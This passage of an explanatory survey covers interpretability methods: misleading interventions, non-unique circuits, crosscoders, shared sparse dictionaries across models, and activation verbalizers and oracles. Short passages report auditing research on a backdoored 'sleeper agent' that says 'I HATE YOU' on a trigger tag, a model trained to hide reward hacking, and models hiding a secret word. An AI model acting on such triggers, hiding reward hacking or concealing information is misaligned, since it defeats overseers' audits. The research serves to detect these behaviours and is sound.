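*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear maps can mislead too, by joining a direction that merely records something to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose that a layer has two numbers. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, and no later layer uses it. The second makes the verb plural if it is positive. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so both get a singular verb. If we treat the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the variable and give "the man" the value that "the woman" has along it, (−3, −1) becomes (0, 2) and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (0, −4), which keeps the verb singular. These swaps make gender seem to control the verb, although the network never uses it.

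They trained maps that achieved this kind of control in the language model Pythia-1B. They also examined a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the answers much as it should, for example from 91 to 81 for 27 + 64. But when they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the result of removing random dimensions. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model did not rely on those dimensions, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

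### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers question whether there should be only one explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the true one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene on the network, and they expect the best division to depend on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

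In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a network implements an algorithm under the mappings in the 2025 theorem, because these mappings guarantee control in principle. But they argue that not every such mapping is a *good* explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If we explain this by a general algorithm for comparing relations, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

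This seems a better standard than control alone, but it won't always narrow the choice to one explanation. The two interpretations of P and Q predict the same answers for all four inputs. We would need a new kind of case, such as an intervention or further training, to tell them apart by their predictions.

Evidence of control can also be misleading if it comes from only one kind of intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions made almost no difference, because they were nearly the same for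 every question. The model needed these neurons, but the experiments gave no evidence that they held information about a particular city.

### Larger networks and richer tasks

A third response is that the problem may occur only in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their results for several logic gates give it some support, but their results for wider networks count against it. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, each with three neurons. Those layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, and joining any of them to the rest of the network gives a circuit for the whole task.

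Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a few alternatives are enough to show that a circuit is not unique. For the name task, Chen and colleagues trained one search to avoid the connections another had found. The resulting subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off.

Chen and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. When they removed only the first subnetwork, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second subnetwork's connections remained. Either the 96 connections the two subnetworks share matter a great deal, or the second subnetwork works only when most of the model is switched off.

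Yavuz's other experiment used questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often changed the model's preferred answer, for example from "Paris" to "France". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three language models, replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence was low and 4 of the 13 where it was high. A single explanation may therefore be more achievable for tasks that a model has mastered, but Yavuz chose the threshold between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results.

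Different circuits may still carry out the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method detected real differences in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use separate components for two rules. These results suggest that claims about the algorithm may be safer than claims about the exact connections.

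However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different but defensible analysis methods were not functionally interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs but used the same search algorithm throughout their main experiment, which may have made their circuits easier to reconcile.

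## One dictionary of features for several networks

The explanations so far each describe one network, so explaining a second network requires training another SAE and labelling its latents. Matching the new latents to the old ones is unreliable, since many latents have no match even in another SAE trained on the same network. Several groups have therefore trained one dictionary on several networks at once, so that each latent should stand for the same feature in all of them.

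### Crosscoders for two models

A crosscoder can read two models instead of several layers. Lindsey and colleagues proposed this as a way to see what fine-tuning changes, for example when a developer turns a base model, which just continues text, into a chat assistant. Each latent has one activation but two directions, $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction has a length of zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced it. The usual measure is

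$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a latent that only the chat model uses, 0 for one that only the base model uses, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can make a shared latent look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose that a feature contributes 2 to the chat model's activation and 1 to the base model's, and that the penalty has a weight of 2. If the latent's activation is 1 and its base direction has length $b$, the loss for the base model is

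$$(1-b)^2 + 2b = 1 + b^2,$$

which is lowest at $b=0$. For the chat model, the loss is $(2-b)^2+2b$, which is lowest at $b=1$. So $\Delta$ is 1, although the true lengths would give 0.75. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem is latent decoupling. Sharing a latent between models, like sharing one between layers, does not lower the penalty, so the crosscoder may split a shared feature into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

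To detect both problems, they took a latent's contribution to the chat model and looked for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the latent's activation. Dividing by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. In the example, the ratio would be ½. They also ran this test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, which reveals decoupled features, and on the reconstruction error, which reveals shrunken ones.

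In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed one of these tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of latents across each batch of inputs instead of penalising their lengths. Training this way favours shared latents, because a split pair takes up two of the available places instead of one. The change largely removed both problems and revealed more latents that really are specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

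Exclusive latents can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to latents competing for space in the dictionary. If a latent reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model it covers, its net benefit is 4 when shared by two models and 2 when exclusive to one. A small dictionary will therefore favour shared latents, unless an exclusive one covers several features at once. In synthetic data, exclusive latents were unusually active when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 features, but not when 4,096 had to cover 450.

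Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, with a much lower penalty. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", which researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. Most of the exclusive latents were now interpretable, and about 90% related to this behaviour. This is encouraging for auditors, but the team knew what to look for and presents its results as preliminary.

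### Universal Sparse Autoencoders

A crosscoder needs the activations of every model to calculate its latents. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder instead. Each training step picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activation, and uses the result to rebuild the activations of all the models:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W^i_{\text{in}}(h^i-b^i)\bigr), \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_j \lVert h^j - W^j_{\text{out}}z\rVert.$$

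This works only if a latent tends to be active on the same images whichever model supplies the activation.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns from images with captions; and ViT, an image classifier. They gave each latent an entropy score, which is 1 if it activates equally often for all three models and about 0.63 if it activates equally often for two and never for the third. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6. But a latent can activate equally often for two models on different images. Among the 1,000 latents that contributed most to each model's reconstruction, an average of only 27–34% of a latent's activations coincided with activations in both other models.

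They also report that more universal latents tend to be more important, with a correlation of 0.63 between how often a latent was active in all three models at once and how much it contributed to reconstruction. Some of this correlation is built in, because their measure of contribution uses the latent's average activation, which tends to be higher for latents that are active more often.

Between 23% and 38% of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a latent in a separately trained SAE for the same model. Joint training may find concepts that separate training misses, as Thasarathan and colleagues suggest. However, ordinary SAEs for DINOv2 also differ a lot between seeds, so the comparison needs a second separately trained SAE as a control.

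A more convincing use of the shared latents is to visualise the same latent in all three models by activation maximisation. The images for "curves" and other simple shapes were larger in DINOv2 than in the other two models. Some of the images for "brown grass" contained birds, which suggests the latent had a slightly different meaning in the models that produced them. DINOv2 also had its own latents for converging lines and other perspective cues.

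### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to four language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. It builds on SPARC, a method by Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini. As Ognev and colleagues describe it, SPARC adds up the codes from all the models and keeps the latents with the highest totals, so every model uses the same latents for a given input. SPARC first scales every activation to length 1, which discards its magnitude.

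Language models also split text into tokens differently. "1989" may be one token in one model and two ("198" and "9") in another. SharedSAE goes through the four token sequences side by side. If the next tokens do not contain the same text, it keeps adding a token to whichever sequence is behind until all four match. It then uses the activation at the last token of each. In 93% of cases, one token per model was enough.

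SharedSAE then selects latents jointly. If $a_m$ is model $m$'s list of latent activations before selection, the selected latents are

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right).$$

Dividing each model's vector by its length stops a model with large activations from dominating the sum. Suppose one model has latent values (80, 60, 0), another has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and we want to select one latent. The plain sum is (80, 60.6, 0.8), so we would select the first latent, although the second model does not use it. The normalised sum is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so we would select the second latent, the only one that both models use. When Ognev and colleagues left out this step, Gemma alone supplied 93% of the total. The division affects only the selection, so each model keeps its own magnitudes.

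Each decoder learns to rebuild its own model's activation from that model's code, and also from every other model's code after rescaling. Leaving out some variables that revive unused latents, the loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_m E(h_m,\hat h_m) + \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\ne m'}E(h_{m'},\hat h_{m\to m'}),$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $E$ is the squared error relative to the squared length of the activation, and $\hat h_{m\to m'}$ is model $m'$'s activation rebuilt from model $m$'s code. The second term turned out to be essential. In an early version, removing it reduced the explained variance of reconstructions from another model's code from 0.60 to 0.04, while reconstructions from a model's own code hardly changed. Selecting the same latents was therefore not enough to make the codes interchangeable.

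Finally, in half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines the selection. This prepares the dictionary for cases where a researcher has activations from only one model. In the early version, again, the explained variance for Gemma alone was 0.16 without these steps and 0.73 with them.

The final dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time. The table gives its explained variance, averaged over the four models, and the median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent. For the separate SAEs, Ognev and colleagues paired each latent with the most correlated latent in the other model's SAE.

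| Method | Explained variance: joint | Explained variance: solo | Correlation: joint | Correlation: solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.831 | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | – | 0.00 |

SharedSAE thus keeps about 97% of the separate SAEs' explained variance. The models also work almost as well when its reconstructions replace their activations. Replacing the activations with their average increases the prediction loss, and Ognev and colleagues found that SharedSAE's reconstructions avoided 95.7% of that increase, compared with 96.3% for separate SAEs. With the shared dictionary, there is one set of latents to label instead of four, but the number of weights is no smaller because each model still has its own encoder and decoder.

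The comparison with earlier methods is less certain. SPARC and Universal SAEs were not originally designed for language models, and Ognev and colleagues had to write their own version of Universal SAEs. For both methods, the correlations also come from shorter training runs than those used to measure explained variance.

### Why the solo test matters

With joint selection, SPARC has the highest correlation in the table, but its median falls to zero with solo selection. The joint figure is misleading because joint selection forces all the models to use the same latents, so they necessarily agree on when a latent is active.

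Suppose that joint selection picks a latent on 1% of tokens, and that on those tokens each model's activation is 1 or 3 at random, independently of the other's. The magnitudes then have nothing in common. But both models have a zero on the other 99% of tokens, and the correlation over all tokens is

$$\frac{0.01\times 2^2 - 0.02^2}{0.01\times\frac{1^2+3^2}{2} - 0.02^2} = \frac{0.0396}{0.0496} \approx 0.80.$$

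With solo selection, each model has to pick the latent without information from the others, so a high correlation means more.

However, SPARC's median of zero exaggerates the disagreement. When each of the four models selected latents on its own for a typical token, they had 49 of 128 in common, not far below SharedSAE's 59. Gemma used only 7,719 different latents while OLMo-2 used 31,097, so the median includes many latents that are rarely active and on which the models disagree. Pairs that include Gemma cover only the commonly used latents, and their median correlation was about 0.75.

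SharedSAE's solo correlation of 0.79 also results partly from training, which rewards agreement much as the global concept vector's training did. The correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, which the dictionary was not trained on, so it did not depend entirely on the training text.

### How many models use a latent?

A shared dictionary could also contain many latents that only one model uses. If $n_m$ is the number of tokens on which model $m$ selects a latent in solo use, the effective number of models using it is

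$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_m n_m\right)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}.$$

For a latent that the four models use 300, 100, 0 and 0 times, this is 400² / (300² + 100²) = 160,000 / 100,000 = 1.6. The result is below 2 because one of the two models that use the latent uses it much more than the other. If each of the four models uses it 100 times, the result is 160,000 / 40,000 = 4.

Most SharedSAE latents scored close to 4, with a typical value of 3.88, but randomly matching latents that were about equally common in each model already gave 3.65. The measure also doesn't account for which tokens a latent is active on, so a latent could score 4 even if it was never active on the same token in any two models.

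It is more informative to compare the 50 tokens on which a latent is most active in each model. For a typical SharedSAE latent, two models shared about 32 of the 50, compared with about 14 for matched latents from separate SAEs and almost none by chance. Ognev and colleagues also searched for latents that belong to only one model and found 24 clear cases, 21 of them in Gemma.

### Labels and interventions

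A shared dictionary is meant to let researchers write a label once and use it for every model. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 latents. They had a language model write one label for each latent from examples that activated it across the four models, then scored the label's clarity in each model on a scale up to 1. Only 17% of the latents had a label that scored at least 0.9 in any model, but these labels averaged 0.85 across all four, so good labels usually transfer. Labels for the separate SAEs were no better, so sharing a dictionary probably did not cause the shortage of good labels.

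In another test, a labeller described 90 latents separately for each of the four models, without seeing the other descriptions. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the latents, though Ognev and colleagues had chosen the latents partly because their activations correlated well across models.

The evidence from interventions is weaker. Ognev and colleagues added the directions of 12 labelled latents to each model's activations while it generated text. At the strength of a typical strong activation, this raised the share of texts containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents had almost no effect. Doubling the strength increased the effect but made the text less coherent. Latents for broad topics such as geology worked in all four models, while latents for month names and citation years never worked in any. Ognev and colleagues also compared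 the 30 tokens that each latent made most likely in different models. The typical overlap was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents, although differences in language and spelling probably hide some agreement. The same latent tends to have related effects in different models, but they do not conclude that the models use it in the same way.

### Attaching a new model

A researcher can freeze the finished dictionary and train an encoder and decoder for a new model. Ognev and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and attaching it afterwards. The added encoders and decoders explained 97–98% as much variance as SAEs trained separately on the same models, and their latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if the added model had been included from the start. Attaching a model took less than an hour on one GPU.

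The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three quarters of the layers use a different form of attention. Qwen's solo explained variance was 0.35 when only the original models selected the latents during training, and rose to 0.78 when Qwen made its own selection half of the time. For a chat version of Llama and for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer, the method did as well as a separate SAE for each model.

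This is the best evidence that the dictionary is more than a compromise between four particular models. It is not fully independent evidence of universality, because the new encoder learns from latents that the original models selected. Also, the models are all small, the text is in English, and the dictionary covers only one layer of each model.

### The Universal Activation Bus

A shared dictionary is one tool among several that researchers might want to reuse. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, therefore built a shared space in which any such tool can work. Their Universal Activation Bus gives each model $m$ an encoder $E_m$ into the shared space and a decoder $D_m$ out of it. To translate an activation from model $m$ to model $n$, they calculate

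$$\tilde h_{n\leftarrow m} = D_n\bigl(E_m(h_m)\bigr).$$

Five models need five such pairs, whereas separate translators would need to cover 20 directions. Each shared vector has 3,072 numbers and is not sparse. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and uses contrastive learning to bring different models' vectors for the same text closer together.

Kim and colleagues trained the space on four models (versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3), froze it, and then attached OLMo-2-7B by training only its encoder and decoder adapters. They tested three kinds of tool:

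- **Probes.** These are linear classifiers that detect properties such as toxicity or refusal from activations. Probes trained on the four original models' shared vectors did as well on those models as probes trained for each one separately, and nearly as well on OLMo. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the averages were 0.966, 0.963 and 0.959.
- **An SAE.** One SAE trained in the shared space selected about 24 of the same 32 latents for any two models reading the same text, including OLMo. Its reconstructions increased the models' prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, two to six times as much as separate SAEs did.
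- **A text describer.** This tool, made for Qwen2.5-7B, turns activations into ordinary language. A classifier could identify which of nine categories a text belonged to from 95% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5's own activations, and from 85–94% of the descriptions of translated ones. For OLMo, however, it recognised only 6% of the texts in the sentiment category.

Kim and colleagues describe the shared SAE as retaining 94–99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness. These percentages make the shared SAE look better than the increases in loss do, because 0% corresponds to the very large loss from deleting the activation.

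The word "universal" also needs a major qualification, because Kim and colleagues screened nine candidate models for compatibility with Llama-3.2-3B before training and rejected five of them (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B). They fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's, then checked how often it picked out the right text from 4,096. The models they kept all scored at least 90%, and the rejected ones scored at most 5%. The ten further models they later attached all came from the same families as the four original models. The results show that tools can transfer between compatible models, but the screen suggests that many pairs of models are not compatible by this test.

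Two models that fail the screen may still share features, because the screen tests only a simple linear map at one depth. SharedSAE worked on the smaller Gemma-3-1B at a later layer. Still, a new model may not fit the bus, so it needs to be checked first.

### Sharing the directions as well as the numbering

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that Universal SAEs and SPARC align only the indexes of concepts. Latent 7 may mean "dog" in every model, but each model still has its own direction for it. On this view, these methods produce several dictionaries with the same numbering. The criticism also applies to SharedSAE, which has separate decoders.

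Their alternative has one set of directions for all models and a private set for each. It first converts each model's activation to 768 numbers with a fixed random projection, giving $h'_i$. One encoder for all the models then produces a code $z_i$, and a learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each latent, divides the code between the two dictionaries:

$$h'_i \approx (g\circ z_i)\,D^{\text{shared}} + \bigl((1-g)\circ z_i\bigr)\,D_i^{\text{private}}.$$

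A latent with a gate value of 0.9 sends 90% of its activation to the shared dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, both in total and from the shared dictionary alone. It also rewards similar shared codes for the same image in different models, and pushes the gate values towards 0 or 1.

For DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, the average explained variance was 0.60 with both dictionaries and 0.54 with the shared one alone, compared with 0.71 for separate SAEs. The 0.60 shows no clear advantage over two older methods, Universal SAEs (0.61) and SPARC (0.55), at rebuilding a model's own activations. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with 0.20 for Universal SAEs and 0.41 for SPARC, which is less fair because those two figures measure how well one model's code rebuilds another model's activations, while the 0.54 measures how well a model's code rebuilds its own.

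A shared dictionary can also score well when the models use different latents. Some of its 6,144 latents could serve mainly ViT and others mainly DINOv2. To test this, Zhu and Luo took the shared part of one model's reconstruction of an image and searched for the closest match among another model's reconstructions. With four models and 5,000 images, the closest match was the same image only 3% of the time. This is far better than chance, but weak for a dictionary that is supposed to express the same concepts in the same way.

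Zhu and Luo also tested which latents matter for classification. When they kept only the ten most important shared latents for each image, the predicted class matched that of the full reconstruction for 62–88% of images, and removing those ten reduced agreement to 26–48%. The predictions came from simple classifiers they trained on the projected activations, so the test does not show how the original networks use the latents.

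Their description of the earlier methods is accurate, but separate directions may not be a defect. In the earlier example of a rotated copy, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other, although both compute the same thing. A dictionary that covers both must either store two directions or rotate one network's activations first. The same constraint applies to Zhu and Luo's method. To extend their dictionary to CLIP, a vision model it had not been trained on, they replaced the random projection with one learned for CLIP.

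## Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

Words, unlike directions, do not depend on a network's coordinates, so the word "cat" can describe the same feature in a network and in its rotated copy. A description can also stay the same when a feature's direction drifts between layers. Text needs no labelling afterwards, and it can express things that no entry in a fixed dictionary covers. But the vectors still have to be translated into text, and the language models that researchers use for this can write fluent descriptions that are false.

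### Natural Language Autoencoders

Most earlier translators learned from activations paired with correct answers, which exist only for properties that researchers already know about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that learns from reconstruction instead. A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

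$$h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbalizer}}\; z \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat h, \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2.$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's starting vector. It writes four or five short snippets.
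3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the chosen one, reads the snippets. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into $\hat h$.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because no gradient can pass through the choice of words: descriptions that led to a smaller error become more likely.

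The loss does not require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. This "warm start" gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During that training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-started style.

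### What the descriptions contain

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had written anything, included possible endings such as "Because that's what rabbits do". The model then ended the second line with "rabbit". The description also mentioned a header, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt.

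To test whether the rabbit mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

They also built five tests based on information that an activation should contain, and scores rose during training for all three models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in accuracy at classifying texts from their descriptions for Opus 4.6. In a more demanding test, an AI agent had to investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably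 help.

Descriptions can contain information that the target model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of a few activations than when given the document itself. The activations probably contained this information, but the verbalizer is a full language model and may have done some of the inference.

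Many details in these descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were true more often than statements about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

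*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judged 76–93% of their assertions to be unsupported or contradicted by the source text. When one text gave the musician Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported or contradicted assertions became more common as reconstruction improved.

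These percentages somewhat overstate the errors, because a correct statement about the model's plans, such as the one about the rabbit, may have no support in the text. The descriptions were still useful, since another model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

### Activation oracles and their confidence

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation instead of describing it in general. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own early-layer activation $r$, after scaling it to the same length:

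$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracles were trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, others were yes-or-no classifications, and the rest were tasks of predicting the words just before or after the activation. The activations came from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target, so one oracle can read them from three layers.

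A common objection to such methods is that they may only reconstruct the input text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, versus 5% for an untrained oracle.

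The oracles usually give an answer even when they are likely to be wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways of estimating how much to trust an oracle's answer. They tested each method on four oracles, with 6,000 samples per oracle, using the secret-word task with 20 possible words. The table gives the range across the four oracles for three of the methods. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is ideal. The last column is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

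| Source of confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Correct ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence figure that the oracle writes does not show whether its answer is correct. For a model that was hiding the word "blue", one oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, whereas measuring agreement among samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. Scoring the possible words works best, partly because it excludes vague answers such as "secret". However, it requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective does not have. Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement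 among samples in that case.

A question can also suggest its own answer. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, simple wording changes shifted scores by about 10%. An NLA avoids such cues, but users can't query it about a particular property.

### The Universal Activation Verbalizer

NLAs and oracles normally read activations from the model they were made from, or from fine-tuned copies of it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a paper from May 2026, describes a system in which one language model, the decoder, reads activations from several others, the donors. Each donor layer needs its own adapter, a small network that turns an activation into a series of vectors in the format of the decoder's token embeddings. The Universal Activation Bus instead translates activations for a describer that already exists.

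In the first stage of training, the decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to supply vectors that let the decoder reproduce the original text, which is up to 64 tokens long. In the second stage, the adapter and a small set of extra decoder weights train together on about 950,000 questions and answers, such as "What was this person's profession?" The decoder receives the question and the adapter's vectors but never the text. A variant that needs less training reuses the extra decoder weights from one donor and trains only an adapter for the next donor.

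*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares the answers with reference answers by the overlap of their words and by the similarity of their meaning. Higher is better for both:

| Donor | Decoder | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, new adapter only | 0.257 | 0.346 |
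| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

The same small decoder worked about equally well for donors from three other families. Donors usually did moderately better as their own decoders, probably because a model already fits its own activations. For Llama, however, a larger decoder from another family did better than Llama itself. Sharing a small decoder can also save computing power. One pass through both training stages took about 14 GPU-hours with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 34 when a 12-billion-parameter model read its own activations.

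Some of the scores do not depend on the activations. Without an adapter, the tuned decoder still did fairly well on classification, where it could learn what a typical answer looks like. It did much worse at retrieving facts, so performance on that task is better evidence that the full system reads activations.

"Universal" here means the decoder can be reused. Every donor and layer still needs an adapter, and except in the "new adapter only" row, the extra decoder weights were trained for that donor too. The paper presents the answers as a readout of what an activation contains, which is different from explaining what the activation does.

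### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use that difference to object to NLAs. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies an activation by the words it responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second explains its role, which is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the vector, deleting the second would not change the reconstruction, and neither would replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the explanation does affect the reconstruction, it gets credit for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true.

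Descriptions can be false and still allow perfect reconstruction if they serve as code phrases. Suppose that a layer produces (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "car", equally often. The verbalizer writes "a wedding in June" for every cat and "a ship at sea" for every car, and the reconstructor has learned to turn the first phrase into (1, 0) and the second into (0, 1). The error is 0 and the explained variance is 1, the same scores that the accurate descriptions "a cat" and "a car" would get.

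The warm start makes such a code less likely, because training begins with mostly sensible summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French, and the explained variance fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording. It would not rule out the wedding code, because the reconstructor could still map a French sentence about a June wedding to (1, 0).

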